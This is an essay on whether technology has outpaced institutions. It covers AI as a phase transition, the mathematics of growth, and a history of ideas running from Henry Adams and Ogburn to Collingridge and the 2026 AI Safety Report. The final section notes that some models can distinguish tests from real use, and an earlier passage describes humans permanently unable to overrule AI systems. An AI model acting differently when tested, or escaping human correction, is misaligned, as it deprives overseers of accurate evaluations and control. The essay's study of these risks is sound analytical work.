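# Has Technological Change Outrun Human Institutions? The Case for AI as a Phase Transition and an Existential Risk

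## The claim that change has outrun institutions

People who say technological change has outrun human institutions mean that technology now advances faster than laws, government agencies and habits of thought can adjust, and that the shortfall has become dangerous. Writers have made versions of this claim since the American historian Henry Adams did in 1904, and the technology writer Azeem Azhar calls the shortfall the "exponential gap". In the version current in 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) is the decisive technology and the danger extends to human extinction. In its bluntest form, common in online writing about AI risk, the claim is that technology grows exponentially, institutions adapt linearly, and the mismatch will end in a sudden, irreversible "phase transition".

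Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, make a more careful case. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. AI systems already write most of the code at such companies. If they take over most of the research that improves AI, the group argues, each better system would speed up work on the next, and years of progress might fit into months or less. In such an intelligence explosion, dangerous abilities, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, would arrive sooner, and society would have less time to avoid them or adapt. The group calls its evidence preliminary and gives reasons why the strain might be milder. AI could surpass people in mathematics or hacking long before it surpasses them in general, which would leave time to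 respond, and even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for experiments and supply chains.

In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei writes that the US Congress can take several years to act, and he expects AI to go from a toy to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses in that time. He grants that legislation is often slow for good reason, because governments hold grave powers and should rarely use them in haste.

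### Four premises

The claim combines four premises:

1. Acceleration: technological change is speeding up.
2. Threshold: beyond some level, the effects of technology differ in kind as well as in size.
3. Bounded adaptation: institutions adapt at a pace that has an upper limit.
4. Catastrophe: the resulting gap can cause an existential catastrophe.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. A technology can improve ever faster while its effects only get larger, with no threshold. A technology can also cross a threshold without accelerating, just as someone who adds one brick of uranium a day to a reactor will eventually start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Institutions may be slow to deal with a technology that has hardly changed in decades, and their slowness usually leads to lost money or injustice rather than catastrophe. A catastrophe could also come without a widening gap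 between technology and institutions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that if safeguards start out too weak, improving them exactly as fast as AI improves does not ensure adequate protection.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, points out that if every process in history ran faster by the same factor, the same events would simply happen sooner. Problems arise when some things don't speed up with the rest, above all human thought and discussion and the fixed schedules of political bodies. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 in a world where everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

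Current versions of the claim usually place the threshold at transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. In a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra defined the term measurably as AI that causes gross world product, the world economy's total yearly output, to grow by about 20–30% a year. At those rates output would double every three or four years. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, according to economist David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

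An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the risk of one. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed half of humanity but left the survivors able to rebuild would not qualify. The definition might well cover a world in which people lived comfortably under AI systems that they could never again overrule.

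### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Speeding up" can mean that a quantity grows by more each year than the year before, or that each doubling takes less time than the last. People arguing about acceleration often switch between these meanings. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so it speeds up in the first, weaker sense, but its doubling time stays the same. Doubling times shrink only when growth is faster than exponential, as in hyperbolic growth, where the percentage itself rises with the level reached.

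The three curves can look alike at first. In the table, all three start at 1 and grow at an initial rate of 10% a year.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 20 | 3.0 | 7.4 | no value |

One equation, which Roodman uses with slightly different letters, covers all three:

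dy/dt = a·y^(1+B)

Here y is the quantity that grows, dy/dt is how fast it is growing, a is a positive constant, and B sets how strongly dy/dt depends on y. When B = −1, dy/dt equals a, so growth is linear. When B = 0, dy/dt is proportional to y, so growth is exponential. Any B above 0 gives hyperbolic growth. The table uses B = 1 and a = 0.1.

To see why every positive B leads to infinity at a finite date, turn the equation round and ask how long each small gain takes: dt = dy/(a·y^(1+B)). Adding up these times from a starting level y₀ to some higher level y gives

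t = (y₀^(−B) − y^(−B))/(aB)

As y grows without limit, the term y^(−B) shrinks to zero, and the total time approaches y₀^(−B)/(aB). This finite time gives the date of what is called the finite-time singularity. Counting doublings leads to the same result. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before it. With B = 1, each takes half as long, so infinitely many doublings fit into twice the length of the first. Even with B = 0.1, where each takes 93% as long, all of them together take only about 15 times as long as the first. At B = 0, every doubling takes the same time, so the total is infinite.

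The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes capability will actually become infinite. Researchers who use hyperbolic equations typically expect growth to depart from the curve before the date when it reaches infinity, perhaps by flattening into an S-shape, as exponential growth usually does in the end. A hyperbola could still describe the growth before then better than other curves do, over a very large range of capability.

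Ord also shows how much the singularity depends on the form of the equation. If growth follows dy/dt = y·log(y), doubling times shrink towards zero but y stays finite at every date. Real feedback loops work in steps, because someone has to design, train and test each AI system before it can help to build the next. If each step takes at least some minimum time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but no amount of improvement per step produces a singularity. This does little to weaken the acceleration premise, since an institution that works at a fixed pace would be in difficulty under either kind of growth, long before any singularity.

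### Phase transitions and thresholds

The phrase "phase transition" comes from physics, where it means an abrupt change in how a system behaves when a smoothly changing condition passes a critical value. Physicists call the adjustable condition the control parameter and the quantity that distinguishes the phases the order parameter. In the standard example, water boiling at sea level, the control parameter is temperature, and density can serve as the order parameter. Between 20°C and 99°C, the density of water falls by about 4%. At the critical value of 100°C, it falls by a factor of about 1,600 as liquid becomes steam, without any warning in the steady rise in temperature.

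The jump also depends on pressure. At higher pressure, water boils at a higher temperature and the difference in density between liquid and steam is smaller. At 374°C and about 218 times normal air pressure, the difference vanishes. Physicists use the term "critical point" only for this combination of temperature and pressure. Beyond it, water passes from liquid-like to gas-like with no jump, so the same substance can change abruptly or gradually depending on a second condition, in this case pressure.

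A phase transition can be harder to reverse than to start. Ice melts at 0°C, but very pure water, cooled without disturbance, can stay liquid to nearly −40°C. Between those temperatures, whether the water is solid or liquid depends on its history, an effect called hysteresis. The social counterpart would be a change that persists after people have removed its cause. This matters most to anyone worried about permanent loss, because a transition without hysteresis, however alarming, would be reversible.

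Writers on AI use the term much more loosely, and for opposite purposes. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) describes faster-than-exponential growth as approaching a "critical transition or regime change" around 2050, give or take 20 years, because existing kinds of growth are saturating while crises in different domains become more closely linked. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), the computer scientist Masoud Makrehchi uses "phase transitions" for rapid changes that societies managed to govern, such as the spread of printing, and contrasts them with a true singularity, for which Makrehchi finds no historical example. Calling AI a phase transition therefore doesn't establish whether humanity will survive it. The analogy can be tested only if the writer specifies a control parameter, an order parameter and a critical value.

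Chan and colleagues come close to doing so. Their control parameter would be the share of AI research that AI systems perform, which can rise smoothly, and their order parameter would be the pace of AI progress. At full automation, the outcome depends on the returns to research effort, r, which measures the growth of the automated workforce against the rising difficulty of new discoveries. Progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. This is the same boundary as B = 0 in the growth equation. It is a threshold for the speed of AI progress, and the effects on society may or may not also change in kind.

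An exponential curve on its own has no threshold. Moving forward by a fixed number of years always multiplies its value by the same factor, so all stretches of the same length are scaled copies of each other. The bend, or "knee", that people see in a plotted exponential depends on the range of the axes. On a graph of ten doublings, the curve seems to take off around the seventh or eighth. On a graph of twenty, the first ten doublings look almost flat, at less than a thousandth of the final height.

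Identifying a threshold on such a curve requires a second quantity for comparison. MacAskill and Moorhouse use human research effort, which they estimate grows about 4% a year, while AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year if the trends of early 2025 continued. Suppose AI contributes 1% as much as human researchers in some year. At these rates, it would contribute 24% as much a year later and nearly six times as much the year after that. Within two years, total research effort would go from depending almost wholly on people to depending mostly on machines, even though neither growth rate had changed.

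### Response time against doubling time

The same kind of comparison gives the third premise a number. Let L be an institution's response time, from noticing a change to acting on it effectively, and let D be the doubling time of the technology. While the institution responds, the technology grows by a factor of

2^(L/D)

During the five years it takes to make a law, a technology grows by a factor of 1.4 if it doubles every ten years, 5.7 if it doubles every two years, and about 33,000 if it doubles every four months. With a ten-year doubling time, lawmakers end up regulating something recognisably like the thing that prompted the bill. Drug approval is slower still. Amodei says a candidate drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European system.

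The formula also shows a weakness in the slogan about exponential technology and linear institutions. If D is constant, an institution whose rules always suit the technology of L years ago stays behind by the same factor, 5.7 in the two-year case. That factor grows only if doubling times shrink or the institution responds more slowly. A linear institution, which adapts by equal steps, falls further and further behind. Suppose it and the technology both start at 1, and the institution adds 1 each time the technology doubles. After five doublings the technology has reached 32 and the institution 6, and after ten they have reached 1,024 and 11. Calling institutions linear assumes that real legislatures and agencies fit this second description, which only evidence can establish.

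Either the response time L or the doubling time D can change. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives, which would shorten L. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing the improvement of AI so that risk prevention can keep up, which would lengthen D. With a four-month doubling time, cutting the response from five years to one reduces the factor from 33,000 to 8. Keeping the five-year response and stretching the doubling time to eight months reduces it only to about 180. Makrehchi offers a similar but rougher test, in which AI remains a normal technology if labour markets, schools and law adapt within years, and looks like a break with the past if it overwhelms them within months.

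All of this depends on which quantity is doubling. The first four rows below use growth rates that MacAskill and Moorhouse gave in March 2025, and the last uses Roodman's figure for the world economy.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth during a five-year response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AI systems that available hardware could run | 25-fold | 2.6 months | about 10 million-fold |
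| Computing power in notable frontier training runs | 4.5-fold | 5.5 months | about 1,800-fold |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 3-fold | 7.6 months | about 240-fold |
| Human research effort | 4% | 18 years | 1.2-fold |
| Gross world product, 2000–2019 | 3.7% | 19 years | 1.2-fold |

The choice of row can make any parliament look hopelessly slow (the top row) or make the problem seem to disappear (the bottom row), but none of the five rows measures how hard AI is to govern. If every doubling of computing power added the same few points to a test of ability, exponential growth in spending would produce only linear progress, and institutions that adapt at a linear pace might keep up. But even a small gain in ability could matter enormously if it let a novice build a biological weapon. Ord finds it "remarkably unclear" what the growing quantity in such models should represent, since researchers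 have no agreed measure of intelligence.

Response times vary with the problem too. Chan and colleagues suggest that attack and defence in cybersecurity could both move at the speed of AI. They are less evenly matched in biology. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time.

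## Henry Adams's phases and William Ogburn's cultural lag, 1904 to 1922

Henry Adams based his version of the claim on the power that society got from coal, which he used as a measure of progress. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography *The Education of Henry Adams*, he roughly estimated that this power doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Part of the increase came from better engines, which by 1900 got three to four times as much power from each ton of coal as engines had in 1840. Six doublings make a 64-fold increase in power, so by his figures the tonnage of coal grew only 16- to 21-fold, doubling every 14 or 15 years.

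Adams tried the ten-year rule on ocean steamers. In 1905 anyone could cross the ocean for a small sum on a 30,000-horsepower steamer. Halving that figure once a decade, seven times, gave him 234 horsepower for 1835, which he called accurate enough for his purposes. He named no actual ship of 1835, and because the 234 comes from the rule itself, it supports the rule only if real engines of the time were about that size.

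If the rule had held, ships would have reached about 30 million horsepower by 2005. The most powerful ships in service today, nuclear aircraft carriers, have a few hundred thousand. Adams knew the objection that such growth has to stop. He wrote that scientists had taken this for granted fifty years earlier, but had since learned from the discovery of radium that force was inexhaustible.

A constant ten-year doubling is ordinary exponential growth. For doubling times to have shrunk, progress must have been slower before 1800, and Adams had no statistics for that period. He suggested a doubling time of fifty or twenty-five years for the eighteenth century and thought the choice mattered little. He added that one could instead suppose that each century's force was the square of the previous century's.

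Squaring a force every century produces faster-than-exponential growth. A force of 2 in 1500 would become 4 in 1600, 16 in 1700, 256 in 1800 and 65,536 in 1900, doubling once in the first century, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. Apart from a constant, this is the equation dy/dt = y·log(y), Ord's example of growth that keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity. But a force of 1 in 1500 would still be 1 today, and whether a force counts as 1 or 2 depends on the unit. Adams wrote that this formula was simple and convenient, but that any other would do as well.

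Adams worried that people could not learn fast enough. He thought that by 1900 the average mind could no longer understand science, and that an American of the year 2000 would control unlimited power and face problems beyond the range of any earlier society. If the acceleration lasted one more generation, it would require "a new social mind". He conceded that the human mind had coped for five or ten thousand years and that nothing yet proved it would fail, "but it would need to jump". The chapter contains early forms of the threshold and bounded-adaptation premises, with hardly any evidence for either. Coal output shows how much power people had to cope with but doesn't measure how well they were coping.

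### A date for the end of thought

Five years later Adams tried to date the jump. He finished "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" on 1 January 1909, but the *American Historical Review* declined it. After Henry's death, his brother Brooks published it in the collection *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919).

The title refers to the phase rule of Willard Gibbs, a Yale physicist. Gibbs published it in 1876, and chemists at first found it too mathematical to follow, according to Chemistry World's *150 years of Gibbs' phase rule*. In modern notation the rule is

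F = C − P + 2

C is the number of independent chemical components, P the number of phases present together, and F the number of conditions, such as temperature and pressure, that can vary independently while those phases remain. Liquid water has one component and one phase, so F is 2, and temperature and pressure can both vary. When water and steam exist together, F is 1, and the pressure fixes the boiling point. The rule does not include time or set an order in which phases must occur.

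Adams granted that Gibbs's phase "was not the Phase of History". He kept the idea of a substance that changes state abruptly, but made human thought the substance and replaced pressure with "attraction" and temperature with "acceleration". He then looked for a law of motion, and first tried gravity, comparing the course of thought since 1600 with the path of a comet that swung round the sun in 1843. The comet sped up far too slowly to match society's power, which by his reckoning had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900, a thousandfold increase.

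So Adams turned to electricity and what he called its "law of squares", by which the average motion of each phase is the square of the one before. In real electrical theory, the square applies to distance, so the force between two charges falls to a quarter when the distance between them doubles. It doesn't determine how long one period of history lasts compared with the next.

Adams dated the phases by assuming that each one's length in years was the square root of the one before. He started with a Mechanical Phase of 300 years, from 1600, the age of Galileo and Bacon, to 1900, when radium and electromagnetism were upsetting the old physics.

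- The Religious Phase before it lasted 300² = 90,000 years.
- The Electric Phase after it would last √300, or about 17.5 years by his rounding, until 1917.
- The Ethereal Phase would last √17.5, or about four years, until 1921.

Adams named the last phase after the ether, the invisible medium that physicists then believed carried light. In his scheme, thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. He suggested that thought might then settle into a long stationary period, or that people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as water turning into vapour.

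If the Mechanical Phase ran a century longer, to 2000, the next two phases would last 20 years and about 4.5 years and end in about 2025. Adams called the effect on the last term negligible. The last phase does grow by only a few months, but the end date moves by more than a century. The date therefore depends almost entirely on when the historian thinks the Mechanical Phase ended. Adams considered 1870, about when the dynamo came into use. With that date, thought would have reached its limit in 1890, nineteen years before he finished the essay.

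Both of his published dates have passed. Einstein's 1905 theory of relativity had made the ether unnecessary, so physicists did not spend the years around 1920 learning to think in terms of it. The later date fell in the middle of the AI boom, but that is no evidence for his rule, because Adams reached the date by adding a hundred years to see what difference it made.

### Why the square root cannot work

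The arithmetic has a deeper fault that better dates would not fix, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years gives 17.3 years, but the same span written as 3,600 months gives 60 months, or five years. The next table applies Adams's rule to the Mechanical Phase, 1600 to 1900, in five units.

| Unit | Religious Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End of thought |
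|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries | 900 years | 173 years | 132 years | 2204 |
| Decades | 9,000 years | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Years | 90,000 years | 17.3 years | 4.2 years | 1921 |
| Months | 1.1 million years | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Days | 33 million years | 11 months | 18 days | 1900 |

A real regularity in history could not depend on whether people count in months or decades. A rule about ratios would have avoided this problem. If each phase lasted one-seventeenth as long as the one before, the unit would make no difference, and infinitely many phases would fit between the end of the Mechanical phase and 1919. That would be a finite-time singularity, as in hyperbolic growth.

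Thought ends in 1921 only because Adams stopped applying his rule there. The rule itself has no end point. Repeated square roots of any number above 1 approach 1, so the phases after the Ethereal would last about 2 years, 1.4 years, 1.2 years and so on. Because every phase would last more than a year, the sequence would go on forever.

### What readers made of the physics

An *American Heritage* article on the two brothers calls the rule of phase in history "meaningless" when closely examined. In *History, Science, and Metaphor*, the literary scholar Eric Hatch finds that Adams's physics was unsuccessful as science and still Newtonian when physics was moving beyond Newton. But he thinks the dynamo works as a poetic image for a power that reason had produced and could not grasp.

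Hatch also compares Adams with the electrical inventor Nikola Tesla, who in 1900 likewise described humanity as a mass pushed along by a force. Tesla gave humanity's energy as half its mass times the square of its velocity, and concluded that progress had no practical limit. Adams and Tesla used much the same mechanics but reached opposite forecasts, which suggests that the forecasts came from something other than the mechanics.

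The historian Keith Burich reads Adams more sympathetically. *Henry Adams' Annis Mirabilis* (1991) argues that Adams wanted to show history as a series of unpredictable breaks, and turned to science for analogies after seeing such breaks in the events of 1900. That year Adams concluded that history changed course every thirty years, in 1830, 1860 and 1890, and then decided that the next term was "not 1920, but infinity". If Burich is right, Adams had the idea of a break before he turned to physics, so the physics is not independent support for it.

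Brooks Adams consulted a physicist, Henry Bumstead of Yale, before publishing. Bumstead had studied under Gibbs, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Henry Andrews Bumstead* (2024). He read the papers and came to discuss them, and Brooks wrote that the visit entirely relieved his fear of distorting his brother's meaning through his own ignorance. Brooks reported no verdict from Bumstead on whether the physics applied to history.

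Some critics have doubted that Adams meant the essay seriously. Karl Shaddox, in *Adams's Quest for the Unity of Knowledge*, finds it hard to believe that a historian of his instincts would end his career with an extended joke. Adams was fairly open that he was speculating. The 1904 chapter begins "Images are not arguments", and in 1909 he offered his guess "merely for the amusement of guessing" and left it to physicists to frame a proper formula. Taken as an image, the essay conveys how it felt to live through the arrival of electricity and radium, but it cannot supply a date for a phase change.

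### Ogburn's measured lag

Adams never showed that any particular institution had fallen behind. The American sociologist William Ogburn tried to, and measured the delay in years. Ogburn earned his doctorate in 1911 with a statistical study of child labour laws, and introduced the phrase "cultural lag" in his 1922 book *Social Change*, as *Sociology and Scientism* recounts.

Ogburn distinguished material culture, such as houses, machines and factories, from adaptive culture, the laws, customs and organisations through which people adjust to those things. Art and much of religion belong to neither, since they serve other purposes. When material culture changes, adaptive culture usually follows late, and the lag is the time between the change in conditions and a satisfactory adjustment to them.

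Ogburn's main example was accidents at work. On farms and in small workshops, tools were simple and accidents few, and the common law of negligence, which made whoever was at fault pay, dealt with them tolerably. Factories and railways made accidents common, and often no one in particular was at fault. Injured workers could still sue, but employers had three strong defences. They could argue that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been partly to blame, or had been hurt by a fellow worker's negligence. New York's labour department examined 902 accidents and found that 44% of the injured had received nothing, not even medical expenses.

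Under workmen's compensation laws, injured workers did not have to prove fault and were paid according to the injury. Germany had such a system in 1884. In the United States, courts struck down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York, and no state had one in force before 1910. Five states had laws in force at the start of 1912, 22 by 1915 and 42 of the 48 by 1921. Ogburn dated the adjustment to about 1915.

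The start of the lag was harder to date because nobody had counted early industrial accidents. Ogburn took the 3.5 million men in industrial jobs in 1870 and applied a modern death rate of about one per thousand a year. That gave 3,500 deaths in 1870, and about 100,000 injuries that disabled someone for four weeks or longer. The same method gave 300,000 deaths over the forty years from 1870. Even if the true rate was half as high, he argued, the country already needed compensation laws in 1870. He dated the need to between 1850 and 1870 and estimated the lag at about half a century.

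This lag is longer than a response time, which starts only when an institution notices the problem. Its length also depends on whether lawmakers could have known the solution in 1870. The American delay shrinks to about thirty years if counted from 1884, when Germany's law provided a working model.

Those thirty years are poor evidence for an upper limit on how fast institutions can adapt. Ogburn himself pointed out that the idea of compensation already existed. He blamed the delay on legislatures that met only every two years, attachment to old customs, and above all a divided society, in which one group suffers the accidents and another would have to pay for them. Almost nothing happened for decades, but once enough states wanted the laws, 37 of them brought one into force within ten years, so adaptation does not appear to have come in equal steps.

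Ogburn expected material culture to change faster and faster, because inventions build on earlier inventions, and thought unresolved lags might pile up until a revolution cleared many of them together. If N important changes arrive each year and each takes L years to settle, the number outstanding at any time is about N × L. With a lag of fifty years, society has five unsettled problems at any time if one change arrives each decade, and fifty if one arrives each year. If neither N nor L rises, the backlog stays the same size, however slow the institutions are. Ogburn's prediction therefore depends on change accelerating, which the accident case does not test.

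### Who decides what counts as adapted

To measure a lag, someone has to decide when the old arrangement stopped being good enough. Ogburn recognized this difficulty, writing that no adjustment is ever perfect and that the existing one appears to lag as soon as people think of a better one. He admitted that in some of his other examples, such as legislatures elected by locality and the American handling of foreign relations, the maladjustment was more a matter of opinion than of fact.

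The accident case is stronger because the deaths were real, but it also involves a judgement about whose interests matter. Two of the employers' defences were themselves responses to industry, first developed in cases in England in 1837 and South Carolina in 1841. In 1840 the United States still had fewer than 3,000 miles of railway, so judges had adapted the law to the machine age promptly, in a way that suited employers. From a railway owner's point of view, there was little lag until workers gained enough political strength to change the law again, and describing the delay as slowness leaves out this conflict between employers and workers.

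Another of Ogburn's examples is weaker. He wrote that the Hopi of Arizona still lived on top of steep mesas fifty years after the danger of attack had passed, needlessly carrying water and firewood uphill. Hopi families still live in some of those villages today, so either the lag has lasted about 160 years or the villages have a value that Ogburn's measure left out.

Critics also ask whether technology always moves first. LibreTexts' *Ogburn's Theory* distinguishes hard determinism, in which technology governs social arrangements, from soft determinism, in which it drives change but people can still choose the outcome. Ogburn was closer to the soft version. He allowed that new science or religious ideas could change material culture, and claimed only that most changes in modern times began on the material side.

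Ogburn's own evidence also shows influence in the other direction. Compensation laws made accidents expensive, and employers began campaigns to prevent them. In a group of steel plants that made up about a quarter of the industry, the accident rate fell by about half in the five years after 1912. Ogburn didn't credit the laws with all of this, since losing skilled workers was already costly. But the laws did more than adapt to the machines, because they also influenced how factory owners ran them. Ogburn accepted that a society could in principle have its laws ready before a technology arrived, as Chan and colleagues now ask governments to do for AI, but he thought this would take exceptional planning and prediction.

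## Technology as too fast for law and politics, 1955 to 2021

Ogburn explained each lag by its own causes, such as legislatures that met every other year and employers who did not want to pay. From the 1950s, other writers looked for causes that would make institutions slow to respond to any technology. They disagreed about the causes, and several of their explanations would hold even if technology stopped accelerating.

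### States too small for their technology

In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann attributed the problem to geography. He had helped invent the modern computer, worked on nuclear weapons and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. *Fortune* ran the essay in a series on what America would be like in 1980, and according to The Free Press, the other contributors expected a fabulous future.

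Von Neumann began by arguing, contrary to the usual claim, that faster technology had mostly not made events happen faster. Human reaction times and habits fix most time scales, so people used faster transport and communication to run larger operations in the same time as before. For example, a government that needs a reply from any province within ten days can govern places up to 250 kilometres away if its messengers cover 50 kilometres a day. With trains that cover 500 kilometres a day, it can govern places up to 2,500 kilometres away, which gives it a hundred times the area. At 4,000 kilometres a day it can reach every point on earth, and more speed can't extend its reach any further.

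From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, this expansion relieved the tensions that industry created, because businesses and states could spread into new territory or merge into larger units. By 1955 they were running out of room on Earth. By 1940, even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small as military units. Von Neumann expected that existing nations would soon be as fragile in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

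He did not think banning dangerous inventions would work. Useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, and even military secrecy keeps them apart for only perhaps five years. A ban would also have to be enforced everywhere, and an authority able to do that could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems. He thought people would instead have to rely on a long series of small, correct decisions and, eventually, new political forms.

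Von Neumann's forecasts have a mixed record. He thought that within a few decades energy might be free and people would be altering the climate on a vast scale, and neither happened. He also expected the crisis to develop far beyond earlier patterns by 1980. The world's stock of nuclear warheads did grow from roughly 3,000 in 1955 to more than 50,000 in 1980, but no state used one in war during that time. He seems to have overstated his case against bans. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined, without a world government. Conditions were favourable, though, because few companies made the chemicals and they could develop substitutes.

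Von Neumann's argument is more about scale than speed. A government could respond instantly and still fail, because the harm begins outside its borders. His premise about human time scales may also stop being true. If AI systems began doing research without waiting for people, as Chan and colleagues think possible, faster technology would shorten processes as well as enlarge them.

### How much change people can take

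The American journalist Alvin Toffler argued in *Future Shock* (1970) that the human body limits how quickly people can adapt to change. Ogburn had written about parts of society that change at different rates, while Toffler was more concerned with the gap between the pace of change around people and the "limited pace of human response". He used "future shock" for the stress and disorientation people suffer when they meet too much change in too short a time. He called it a real sickness, though he admitted that no medical index listed it.

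Toffler proposed a physiological mechanism. A new sight, sound or idea sets off what psychologists call an orientation response, in which the pupils widen, breathing and heart rate change, and the body releases a little adrenaline. Longer-lasting demands trigger slower stress hormones. Toffler argued that each response strains the body, so there must be a limit to how many it can stand.

His best evidence came from two US Navy researchers, Ransom Arthur and Richard Rahe. Before three cruisers left San Diego, they asked some 3,000 men on board what had changed in their lives over the previous year. The questions covered new homes, promotions, loans, bereavements and arguments with their wives. After the ships had spent about six months at sea, the researchers compared the answers with the ships' medical records. The 10 percent of men with the most change had suffered one and a half to two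 times as much illness as the 10 percent with the least.

That result is weak evidence about technology, because a sailor of 1840 would have recognised nearly everything on the list and probably seen more of his relatives die. Some of the men may also have been ill already, and quarrelled or changed jobs because of it. Toffler's larger prediction was a "massive adaptational breakdown", but American life expectancy rose from about 71 years in 1970 to about 79 in 2019. APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015), a professional futurist's reassessment, finds people more resilient than Toffler expected, but allows that others could argue the opposite.

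Toffler had a separate explanation for slow organisations, based on a foundry where he had worked as a young man. When a machine broke, the worker told the foreman, who told the production supervisor, who told the maintenance supervisor, who sent a crew. If workers had called the crew themselves, they could have skipped one or two of the four steps up and down the hierarchy. The sociologist Max Weber had considered bureaucracy the fastest form of administration, and Toffler agreed that it once was. But solving new problems takes more information than solving routine ones, and delays do more harm in a fast-changing industry.

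Toffler expected temporary teams to replace permanent hierarchies, and quoted the management professor Warren Bennis, who predicted that bureaucracy would end within 25 to 50 years. More than 50 years later, most governments are still hierarchical. The foundry is also evidence against a fixed limit on adaptation, because removing a step could have let its workers respond sooner without thinking or moving any faster. Even if Toffler was right about the limits of the human body, organisations may still be able to adapt much faster.

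### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its life, and that by the time people discover the bad ones, the economy depends on the technology. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote. One of his examples was the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but no one could have known what its exhaust would do to cities. Once people knew, millions depended on cars for their work.

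Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats this as, in a sense, simply the pacing problem restated. But the pacing problem is about relative speed, and Collingridge's dilemma is about the order in which things happen. Let K be the time from a technology's introduction until people recognise its harm, L the response time, and E the time until changing course becomes very expensive. People keep control of the technology if

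K + L < E

Acceleration does damage when it shortens E more than K and L, for instance when a product gains a billion users before anyone has studied its effects. But a long K is enough to prevent timely control even if the technology never changes. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears decades after exposure, so a government that acted on the first day it had proof would still have been decades late.

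Collingridge proposed ways to keep technology controllable, but Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that later writers cite his dilemma and neglect his remedies. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring systems that tolerate mistakes, and building many small units instead of a few huge ones that need specialised infrastructure. These measures don't require better prediction. They make errors easier to undo, which lengthens E in the inequality above.

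Experience since 1980 has been better than the bleakest reading of the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control usually lags and then catches up. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. Even a radically new engine burns fuel and emits gases that chemists already understand, so K can be short. Opponents of regulation tend to win the early disputes, but their case weakens as pollution grows and control methods improve. According to the Environmental Protection Agency, new American cars now emit 98–99% less of most tailpipe pollutants than 1960s cars did.

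Nuclear power was Collingridge's strongest example, and it turned out better than he feared. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that projected deaths are zero. About 35 people died soon after the Chernobyl accident, and some 4,000 more are projected to die early from cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. According to the article, nuclear power did better than feared because engineers built in several layers of protection, competent operators ran a small number of sites, and the danger was so widely recognised that hardly anyone disputed the need for control.

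According to the same article, however, catching up late works only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. The article also lists risks from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among those that societies have handled badly. That description fits general-purpose AI much better than it fits a power station.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments now receive advice on AI that includes an argument similar to Collingridge's. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

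In Collingridge's version, the technology becomes entrenched, but here a bad rule can become entrenched too. Some current rules decide which AI models need stricter risk management by how much computing power went into training them. Developers have since learned to improve results by using more computing power when a model answers a question, which training thresholds don't count. A rule that was sensible when it was written could soon miss some of the systems it was meant to cover.

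Collingridge also assumed that knowledge of a technology grows with time, which is less certain with AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies keep much of what they know about training data and safety problems private, that tests before release often fail to predict behaviour in use, and that some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. Evidence about one system may also be of little use in understanding its successor. If developers replace a model every few months and a good study takes two years, researchers will always be describing a model that most people have stopped using. The speed of change then lengthens K, which makes the problem worse than Collingridge described.

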